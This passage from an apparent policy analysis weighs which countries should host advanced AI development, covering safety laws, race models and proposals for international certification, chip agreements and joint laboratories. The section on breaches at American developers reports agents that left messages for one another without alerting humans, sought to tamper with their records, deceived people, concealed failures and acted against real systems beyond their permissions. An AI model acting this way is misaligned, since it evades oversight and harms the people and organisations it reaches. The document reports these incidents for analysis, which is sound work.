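The refusal alone does not prove that American pressure caused it. Anthropic could have declined because of timing or confidentiality, and one decision about one model is weak evidence. Even if pressure was the cause, the effect on safety is uncertain. A second set of testers might find dangers that the first missed, particularly if they do not answer to the same administration, but each extra copy or account also gives outsiders another way to reach an unreleased model.

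### Before and after the new laws

Comparing the same developer before and after a law takes effect also controls for differences between companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between two editions of the AI Safety Index. The institute notes that all five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some influence, especially on Meta and xAI, which had shown less interest in safety than the leading companies.

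The documents seem to have changed more than the practice. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. SB 53 does not forbid these changes, because it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks.

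The overall grades show no clear effect of the law either. Between the two editions, one American developer's grade rose, two stayed the same and two fell. Among the Chinese developers, which had much less reason to worry about Californian law, one grade stayed the same and two fell. The comparison is crude, because the institute added two indicators and a new grader between editions, and five months is too short a time for a law to change how a company works.

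Other evidence suggests that developers were disclosing less even before SB 53 applied. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 as major developers published less about their training data and model sizes. A disclosure law may therefore be working even if disclosure does not increase, because developers might have disclosed even less without it. To test this, researchers would need comparable companies that the law does not cover, and very few exist.

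### Breaches at American developers

The events of 2026 suggest that being in the United States does not make a developer safe. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents, some on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another, and none of them alerted a human. METR, which investigated the attack, found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own records to hide what they had done.

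Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported in 2026 that their systems had breached outside organisations during tests. These four companies have the four highest scores on the AI Safety Index, and all were subject to SB 53 and the American government's considerable powers. Neither their voluntary practices nor their location was enough to contain the agents.

Nothing comparable has become public in China. The Straits Times cites a September Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, but there was no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control. The technical papers Colville reviewed describe agents that used network access they already had, and some that crashed a company's own systems, but none that broke out of a properly secured environment.

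Differences in capability, testing and disclosure explain this better than greater care by Chinese developers, though that is also possible. American developers have more capable agents, which are better at escaping, and seem to give them more demanding hacking tests. A Chinese developer that had a similar accident would have to tell the authorities but could keep it from the public. American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either, so Colville gives OpenAI and Anthropic some credit for disclosing their incidents.

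Such accidents also happen at government institutes. Schwab and colleagues mention that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten of its own evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A capable agent in a badly isolated test is dangerous in any country, whoever runs the test.

Some Chinese media blamed the July attack on American AI and pointed out that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 in its response. The opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) cites this as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident cannot establish that, but it complicates the interpretation of CAISI's results. A low refusal rate on hacking tasks is not purely a defect, because a model that readily helps attackers can also help defenders.

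### Wealth, capability and open weights

Chinese developers have much less money than their leading American rivals, which makes it hard to isolate their government's effect on safety practice. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. A company of that size cannot pay for as many safety researchers as OpenAI can, whatever its government wants. Even in California, Z.ai would have been well below the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

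Chinese models also lag behind, although estimates of the gap vary. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the American testers put DeepSeek's V4 model eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. A developer with a less dangerous model has less need for strong safeguards, and one that is behind has more reason to give its weights away to win users. Mistral, which is also behind, publishes its weights too, without direction from the Chinese government.

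The lag may be getting too short to justify weak safeguards. The US standards agency estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Despite the similar results on that test, Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected partners, while Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, a release that cannot be undone.

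As Chinese models improve, it will become clearer whether the difference in openness is a difference between countries. If Z.ai or Moonshot starts keeping its most dangerous models closed without a Chinese government order, its earlier openness probably had more to do with being behind American developers. If the two companies keep publishing weights after catching up, while American developers withhold the weights of similar models, government policy becomes a more likely explanation.

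## Arguments for hosting advanced development in a particular country

Arguments for a particular host country rest mostly on predictions about who would control much more capable AI systems and what they would do with them. Measured differences in safety practice cannot settle where the most powerful AI should be developed, because they come from today's companies and models. Some people want a democracy to host the work. Others mainly want one country to be clearly ahead, or would prefer a smaller country with less use for AI weapons. Still others think speed and care matter more than location.

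### Whether a democracy is a safer host

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known case for developing advanced AI in democracies. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by moving fast and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this advantage to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

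In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a longer essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he worries more about what democracies themselves might do. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that they should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He lists four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advice on strategy.

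This argument assumes that the host government influences who controls AI, that democracies restrain those in control better than autocracies do, and that this restraint will last when AI becomes far more valuable.

Host governments have this influence, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, but perhaps nobody will be able to control the most advanced systems. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* accepts only for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human thinking, would serve the country that built it. A commenter on another post, *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, also calls control "a big if". A system that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco would be as dangerous as one that escaped from Hangzhou. In that case, the choice of host would matter only if it affected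 the chance of an escape, and the breaches of 2026 give no reason to assume American developers are better at preventing one.

Democracies restrain governments through courts, elections and a free press. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to win an injunction against its government like the one Anthropic won against the US government. Voters can also replace leaders who misuse AI, which makes some mistakes easier to reverse.

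These protections work best for citizens. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and the June order was aimed at them. In *About the US vs. China argument*, another forum discussion, a commenter describes the United States as more willing than China to go to war, but wonders whether that is only because it is more powerful. If so, China might behave the same way once it had the most powerful AI. Foreigners still get some benefit from American institutions, as Australians may from California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

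Part of the disagreement is about values. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that some common objections to Communist Party rule, such as its persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs, are less decisive in the long term than they seem. Its author judges the future mainly by people's welfare and concedes that a Chinese-led future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

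Amodei's claim that democratic restraint would last is the least certain part of his argument. A government that wants to use force against its own people normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Autonomous weapons could remove that obstacle. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main worry about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". In a later essay, he calls the world's policymaking apparatus "slow and rickety" and worries that its early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

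The evidence from 2026 is mixed. One court protected Anthropic from retaliation, while another was reluctant to interfere with military procurement during a war. Both cases involved systems much weaker than the ones Amodei has in mind, and a government would presumably try harder to get its way if it thought a model could determine who won a war.

Amodei also has an interest in the argument, since it justifies his company's work and supports denying chips to its Chinese competitors. Critics quoted by The Decoder accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic later put a lot of its business at risk by refusing to drop its limits on military use, which makes the accusation of pure self-interest less convincing.

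The case for democratic hosting gives most people good reason to prefer a democracy to an autocracy, but a democracy could still be an unsafe host. The United States and China both already have capable developers, so no one has to choose a single host. Helping either country mostly changes the gap between them.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Amodei thinks that nobody can stop AI development, but that democracies can gain time by restricting chip exports and use it to build AI more carefully. A country a year ahead of its rivals could spend six months on extra testing and still finish first. This works only if the leader slows down and its rivals do not steal its work or attack it in the meantime.

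Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled a race between two countries. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to x. A country with a careful rival gains by accelerating when:

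(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had. If c is 30, both can stay careful, but only if they trust each other, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. In a version of the model with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development is more profitable in the meantime.

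The two countries start level, so the study does not test the effect of a lead, but its reasoning can be extended to that case. Suppose one country is so far ahead that it would win 90% of the time if both were careful, and 95% of the time if it alone accelerated. Accelerating would gain it only 0.05 × 80 = 4. If c is 10, that gain is less than c, so the country would stay careful. A large lead can therefore reduce how much a country gives up by being careful.

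This result has two weaknesses. First, if officials believe that the winner will dominate the world permanently, A − B might be 1,000 instead of 80, and the same 5% would be worth 50. Second, if the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever the leader does, so the leader has nothing to gain from caution. The second weakness comes from a simplification, since two reckless countries are probably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

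*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that real people with a lead did not reliably become careful. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

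Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing all their points in a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group. In the 60% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, compared with 27 for two who always chose Unsafe. Even so, players in that group chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the first round. The average across all groups was 58%.

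Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The paper charts this but gives no overall percentage for players who were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is fragile because it was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other, and the researchers looked for it only after the data did not support their planned hypotheses.

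The same analysis gives some reason to doubt that leaders who got ahead by taking risks will slow down. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, its coefficients imply that a bigger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again, although the paper does not test that combined effect separately. The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better than the size of the lead did. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were roughly 2.3 times as high.

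The experiment leaves out the harm that a careless developer does to everyone else, because only the winner lost anything from a setback. Real developers therefore have an even weaker selfish reason to be careful than the players did. But a government deciding whether to risk a catastrophe may think more carefully than someone playing for £2.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and made pausing depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the idea that a developer with a lead is more willing to slow down, or at least to promise to. But an American lead over China does not put Anthropic ahead of American competitors such as OpenAI and Google. A country can use its lead to gain time only if its leading companies slow down together, which would probably require an agreement between them or a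 government order.

The change also extended an existing exception. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also notes that companies had begun giving outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. He attributes this partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. American developers were ahead of Chinese ones throughout that period, and they evidently did not use their lead to test for longer.

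A lead can also disappear quickly. Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States because American companies are far from able to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models. A large lead may also be dangerous in itself. If a government believes that a rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless, it may attack first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that such a belief could start a war even if it were false.

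A lead is therefore useful to a country that already wants to be careful and can make its companies cooperate, but it doesn't seem to make a country want to be careful.

### The case for a middle power

A stable middle power such as Canada or Switzerland might seem a better host than either superpower. It has fewer military rivals, so its government would have less reason to demand, as the Pentagon did, that a developer remove safeguards. Its laws might also change less often. The US government has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since January 2025, while Austria promised "legal certainty" when it tried to attract Anthropic.

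However, hosting a frontier developer could easily increase a country's military interest in AI. A government that does not want AI weapons might change its mind if the world's best hacking system were being built in its capital. Some middle powers already have strong military reasons to want advanced AI. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and South Korea faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. The argument therefore applies to only a few countries, and may no longer apply to them once they attract a developer.

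A country's laws can be stable but weak. Outside the EU, none of the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues examined legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A small host country might find it hard to pass stricter rules later because it would depend on the company for jobs and taxes. Anthropic's valuation is roughly equal to Switzerland's annual GDP. In 2023, France tried to protect Mistral from binding EU rules, which suggests that a host might do the same for a much larger company.

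The most serious problem is that a middle power may be unable to protect a developer from larger states. Singapore did not resist when China forced Meta to give up Manus. The Netherlands is in a much stronger position because it hosts ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Yet after American lobbying, the Dutch government stopped ASML from sending those machines to China and later restricted some older models. If a country with a near-monopoly on essential equipment gives in, a host that depends on imported chips probably would too.

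Larger states can also gain control of a company secretly. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned the company and could read many of its customers' messages. A neutral host for frontier AI would be an equally attractive target.

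Supporters could reply that even a host that would lose a confrontation with Washington could make coercion slower and more public, which might be enough to protect a developer from an impulsive order. That would help, but only until the developer needed new chips, because it would soon fall behind if the US refused to supply them. The argument for a middle power is stronger for a developer that does not need to stay at the frontier, or for several countries that could resist pressure together.

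### Whether pace matters more than place

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described two ways of thinking about powerful AI. The "competition" frame is mainly about who develops it, because those people and their government could make decisions that affect everyone. The "caution" frame is mainly about how they develop it, because a rushed project could produce a system nobody controls.

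These frames can lead to opposite recommendations. Someone in the competition frame may want to help a trusted country move as fast as possible, while someone in the caution frame sees that haste as the danger. Karnofsky worried that people would favour competition by default, because helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing an accident and people tend to be overconfident about which side is good.

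If AI development is seen as a competition between countries, a developer should be in the country whose government it trusts most with great power, provided that country can win. If the priority is caution, the developer should be wherever it can most easily delay a release, admit outside testers and coordinate with rivals. The choice of government matters in this case only if it affects the developer's ability to take these steps.

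The choice of host country may greatly affect AI safety. Because most AI compute is in the United States, only the US government could slow most of the world's frontier development at once. Someone concerned only with slowing development might therefore want it to stay there. But this concentration would be harmful if the US government wanted to speed development up. Spreading developers across more countries could then be safer, as long as the new hosts didn't start racing too.

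In her essay in the collection, Sarah Kreps disputes the idea that slower AI development is safer. She argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which governments know that AGI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, because they might misjudge one another and start a war. A faster and more open race could end this uncertainty sooner. Governments could reassure each other by tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use.

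Brundage thinks speed would make such crises more likely. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone can intervene. He also doubts that governments would have time to build the habits and communication channels that helped prevent nuclear war.

Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. Tracking compute would reduce uncertainty even in a slow race, and there would be more time to act on the findings. Her argument is also mostly about war between states. A faster race would not help a developer find out whether its own system was safe, and it would leave less time for testing.

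However, a single careful developer cannot set the pace by itself, because rivals in the same country may not slow down. In the race experiment, people responded strongly to an opponent who took risks. The caution frame therefore needs governments that can make several companies slow down, so it again matters where those companies are.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about values. An American may reasonably care more about being governed by elected leaders than a foreigner does, since the foreigner would have no vote in either case. People also differ over how much danger they would accept to stop a rival government from winning. To use invented figures, two people could agree that racing would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 5% to 10% and cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 40% to 20%, but still disagree about whether to race.

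Researchers could study now whether developers use a lead to be careful. They could record how long each company tests its models before release, then check whether testing gets longer when the company's lead grows. They would have to measure a company's lead over domestic competitors separately from its country's lead over China. Brundage's observation that testing times fell is a start, but it covers a few companies over a short period.

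The value of arriving first is harder to measure. James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that AGI will not let a country escape nuclear retaliation, because the enemy could hide, move or duplicate its weapons and nobody could test a perfect first strike. If he is right, the value of arriving first (A − B in the RAND model) is smaller than many officials assume, and restraint is easier. Nobody can confirm this without a war, but if Chinese developers keep matching American models within months, that would at least show that a commercial lead is brief.

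Court cases will provide some evidence about whether democratic governments can be restrained. If judges quickly review emergency orders against AI developers and overturn the unjustified ones, there will be more reason to trust a democratic country to host advanced development. But such cases cannot show how a government would behave if it had an AI system powerful enough to make courts and voters irrelevant.

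Evidence about whether people can control very capable AI would probably change the most minds. If researchers learned to make such systems reliably follow instructions, the main concern would become who gives those instructions, and the case for hosting development in democracies would be much stronger. If control kept failing as systems improved, it would matter less which country was ahead, and even a government determined to win would have a selfish reason to slow down.

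## Proposals to certify host countries or pool development internationally

A government that wants its developers to slow down needs some assurance that other governments will slow theirs too. Some proposals would hold every host country to a common minimum standard, while others would put advanced development in a project shared by several countries.

| Proposal | Who joins | What outsiders check | What a non-member loses | Where development happens |
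|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | Governments | Each country's AI laws and how well it enforces them | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly their chips | In any certified country, under its own law |
| Inspectorate with a chip agreement | Governments, probably US allies first | Developers, data centres and chips | Advanced chips | In any compliant country, under its own law |
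| Open global investment | Investors anywhere | Company accounts and governance; the host country regulates safety | A share of the profits and votes | In companies based in one host country, with some data centres abroad |
| Joint project | Member governments, perhaps with companies | The project's own work, through its governing board | A say in the project | At shared sites, under a treaty or partnership agreement |

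### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Each country's own regulator would still supervise its developers, and the new body would check whether the country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. An earlier proposal for a similar organisation, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), predicted that governments would at first be reluctant to give such a body decision-making authority. They might accept certification more readily because it leaves regulation to each country.

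Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified country would require licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. The suggested threshold for models is 10^24 training operations, which is a tenth of the EU's and would have covered DeepSeek's V3. A small country without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor its developers, but would impose any penalties itself.

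Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to send those countries chips and models. Governments often leave such penalties to one another because imposing them reduces their own trade. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with a lax country could lose its own certificate.

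This would make a lax country much less attractive to developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $20 billion a year, 90% of it in certified countries. Moving to an uncertified country might save it $500 million a year in testing and delays, but would put $18 billion of sales at risk. In the model of regulatory competition, this lowers the chance that a developer will move to a country that loosens its rules.

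Certification could also cover models that developers never sell. An ordinary market-access rule has little effect on these, but a certified country would have to require a licence to train them. However, a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers just as a careless one would. This is unfair, though it would give the careful developer a strong reason to lobby for better rules at home.

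The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and anyone can download published weights. Trager and colleagues accept that controls designed for physical goods would have to change to work for software. A refusal to export chips would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

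The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, on the grounds that arms control would take longer to negotiate. A government could therefore escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

### How well similar bodies work

The proposal is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), such bodies monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them.

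The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' aviation oversight and publishes the results. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for certification, because aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years and ICAO only began auditing countries in the 1990s.

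In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation oversight did not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The finding stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The penalty seems to have worked, but it came from the American regulator rather than ICAO, and it worked because Mexican airlines badly needed the American market.

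The IMO also relies on its members for enforcement. It made audits of member countries compulsory only in 2016, and it leaves it to ports to detain unsafe ships. AI regulators could not inspect a model trained abroad as easily as ports can inspect a ship.

The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Listed countries therefore have good reason to tighten their controls, as the United Arab Emirates did before leaving the list in February 2024 after two years.

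Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. The FATF itself has found that many countries pass the required laws but use them poorly. An AI certifier would face the same problem if a country created a regulator on paper but gave it no staff.

The United States has treated the FATF's standards more casually. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on a public list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

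The most serious problem for certifying AI hosts is that certification works on countries that need other countries' markets or money, but most frontier development is in the United States. Refusing chips to the United States would achieve little while American companies design most of them, and a country that banned American AI would lose access to the best models. It would be easier to deny chips to China, and the United States has already done much of that without a certifier.

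Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States to join. But it would give the most influence over the standards to the countries that are hardest to punish. Trager and colleagues also concede that members might stop enforcing the rules if a few countries with large markets withdrew.

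Speed is another difficulty. Trager and colleagues thought that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit, and noted that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give slower examples. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months.

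Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest. They also warn that a treaty can usually have wide membership or strict rules, but not both. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a smaller group of countries and adding members later. The first members could agree sooner and would trust one another with more technical information, but countries outside the group would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate.

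### Four institutions built on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that use access to advanced chips to encourage participation.

First, each country would regulate models above a compute threshold, initially about 10^26 operations. Developers would notify their government before a large training run, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and get approval. A developer that refused to comply would be unable to accumulate the chips it needed.

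An International AI Agency would then set common standards and monitor compliance. It would check companies and data centres more directly than certification, which checks governments. It could begin by comparing companies' published promises with what they did. Later it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might answer too late, which would alert the agency without revealing what the chip was computing. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres to check for tampering.

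The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, takes its design from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would stop exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. A registry would track each chip from the factory to the data centre, and the time a chip took to answer a signal could be used to confirm its location. Some chips might stop working without regular permission.

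Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear materials. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

Smugglers could weaken the agreement. Belfield replied in 2024 that smugglers were already trying to get around US export controls, and that most assessments found the amount diverted was small. Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling into China make that reply look weaker. Belfield also accepts that the scheme would be less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with much less compute or with chips spread over many sites.

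The most powerful countries might escape inspection, judging by the nuclear precedent. Trager and colleagues point out that IAEA inspections under the NPT verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. A similar exemption for the leading AI countries would leave most frontier development uninspected. Taiwan could in theory withhold chips from the United States, and the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, but Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and the Netherlands relies on it for defence through NATO.

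Excluded countries might also resent a small group deciding who may have advanced chips. Belfield answers that export controls already work this way, and that the agreement would at least let excluded countries regain access by meeting a standard. This is a good argument for a country that mainly wants to buy chips, but it would be less persuasive to China, which Belfield expects to be outside the agency at first.

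Belfield thinks the system could take years or decades to build. The IAEA's history supports this, as its members took about 13 years from its founding to agree on standard terms for inspections. Countries could adopt the chip registry sooner, since Belfield estimates that a basic version would need reports from only six companies.

The fourth institution would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot project, expand in stages and absorb the remaining projects. The partnership could end much of the competition between allied developers, but it would give a few actors control of the most powerful AI. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country.

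That is probably true if the allies have real control. But if the partnership trained its models in Texas, an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could shut out every British or Japanese researcher there. To keep control, the allies would need some of the chips and a copy of the weights on their own territory, which would make the weights harder to protect from theft.

### A company with shareholders everywhere

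*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The model could involve one company or several. In the one-company version, a corporation registered in the United States might buy its competitors with the government's help. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20% of the shares.

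Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, three classes of share carry equal rights to profits but one, ten or 1,000 votes each. The two classes with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Suppose that, of every 1,000 shares, 900 carry one vote, 99 carry ten and one carries 1,000. Owners of the one-vote shares would receive 90% of the profits but cast only 31% of the votes, while owners of the 1,000-vote shares would cast 35%.

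Even a foreign majority of shareholders could not overrule the host government, because shareholders choose directors and directors have to obey the law. Under Bostrom's model, the United States could still ban an unsafe product, vet staff or halt the development of more advanced AI systems. An export order like the one in June would therefore bind the company whoever owned it. The model is meant to stop the government from taking the company over, taxing it punitively or forcing foreigners to sell their shares.

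Bostrom relies mainly on political pressure to protect the company from government seizure. If wealthy and influential people in many countries owned shares, they would lose money in a seizure and would lobby against it. The company could also keep some intellectual property and data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to American data centres, so that the data centres would stop working if enough of those countries withheld approval.

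Most of these protections would need the host government's consent. The US government could use export controls to keep the company's chips and weights in the country, and officials who review foreign investment can limit foreigners' shareholdings and votes. Having foreign shareholders might even bring more of the company's dealings under the president's emergency powers. The United States also seems very unlikely to let other governments switch off data centres on its territory.

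Bostrom recognises that investors would need stronger assurances and suggests putting them in laws or treaties. He also argues that the fair comparison is with a nationalised American project, in which foreigners would have no ownership or votes. But investors' influence has limits. The Pentagon went ahead with its supply-chain designation of Anthropic even though the company's investors stood to lose a great deal. Seizing the company would be a much bigger step and might provoke more resistance.

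Another objection is that the model gives power to the rich. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project controlled equally by all Americans and nobody else. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the comparison treats a vote in an election as equivalent to a stake in a company. Poorer people could gain some influence if pension funds, charities or their governments bought shares for them.

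The effect on the AI race would probably be modest. Bostrom admits that a chance to buy shares is not enough to make rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make them less desperate to win. The one-company version would also remove the domestic competitors that a company could fall behind if it paused for safety work.

### Where to put a joint laboratory

Governments could instead own a laboratory together. The usual models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Each CERN member has one vote on its council, while Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and use of it. Comsat, an American company, began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes, although other countries gained influence later.

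The members would have to choose a site and negotiate an agreement with its government. CERN, whose site crosses the Swiss-French border, has agreements with both countries that protect it from ordinary police searches and seizures. Similar immunities would make it illegal for a host government to take a joint AI laboratory's weights or forbid its foreign staff to use them. But the immunities could also stop inspectors and courts from intervening if the laboratory was doing something dangerous.

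ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, offers a way to avoid this. Its treaty gives the project immunities but also requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety. In early 2022 the French regulator stopped the reactor's assembly over concerns that included radiation protection. An AI laboratory's agreement could likewise protect its weights from seizure while letting a safety regulator stop a training run. A determined host could still send in the police, but breaking the agreement would anger every other member.

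In December 2003, ITER's six partners split over where to build it. The EU, Russia and China supported Cadarache in France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea preferred Rokkasho in Japan. They did not settle on Cadarache until June 2005. In return for giving up the site, Japan got the right to choose the first director-general, a larger share of the jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned, and research facilities of its own. The EU agreed to pay about half the construction costs.

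The partners signed the treaty in 2006 and hoped to start operating the reactor about ten years later. By 2024 they had moved the start of research to 2034. Much of this delay came from the difficulty of building a new kind of reactor, but the way the partners divided the work also contributed. They supplied parts as well as money so that each country's industry would benefit, and some large parts arrived with defects that needed repair.

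Even the 18-month argument over the site would be too long a delay for an AI laboratory, given how fast AI computing capacity is growing. A smaller group of similar countries might move faster. Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953, and its first accelerator was working in 1957, but four years is still a long time in AI.

A joint AI laboratory would depend on American chips even at a neutral site such as Geneva, much as Intelsat depended on American technology in its early years. An agreement to guarantee the supply of chips might therefore matter more than the site.

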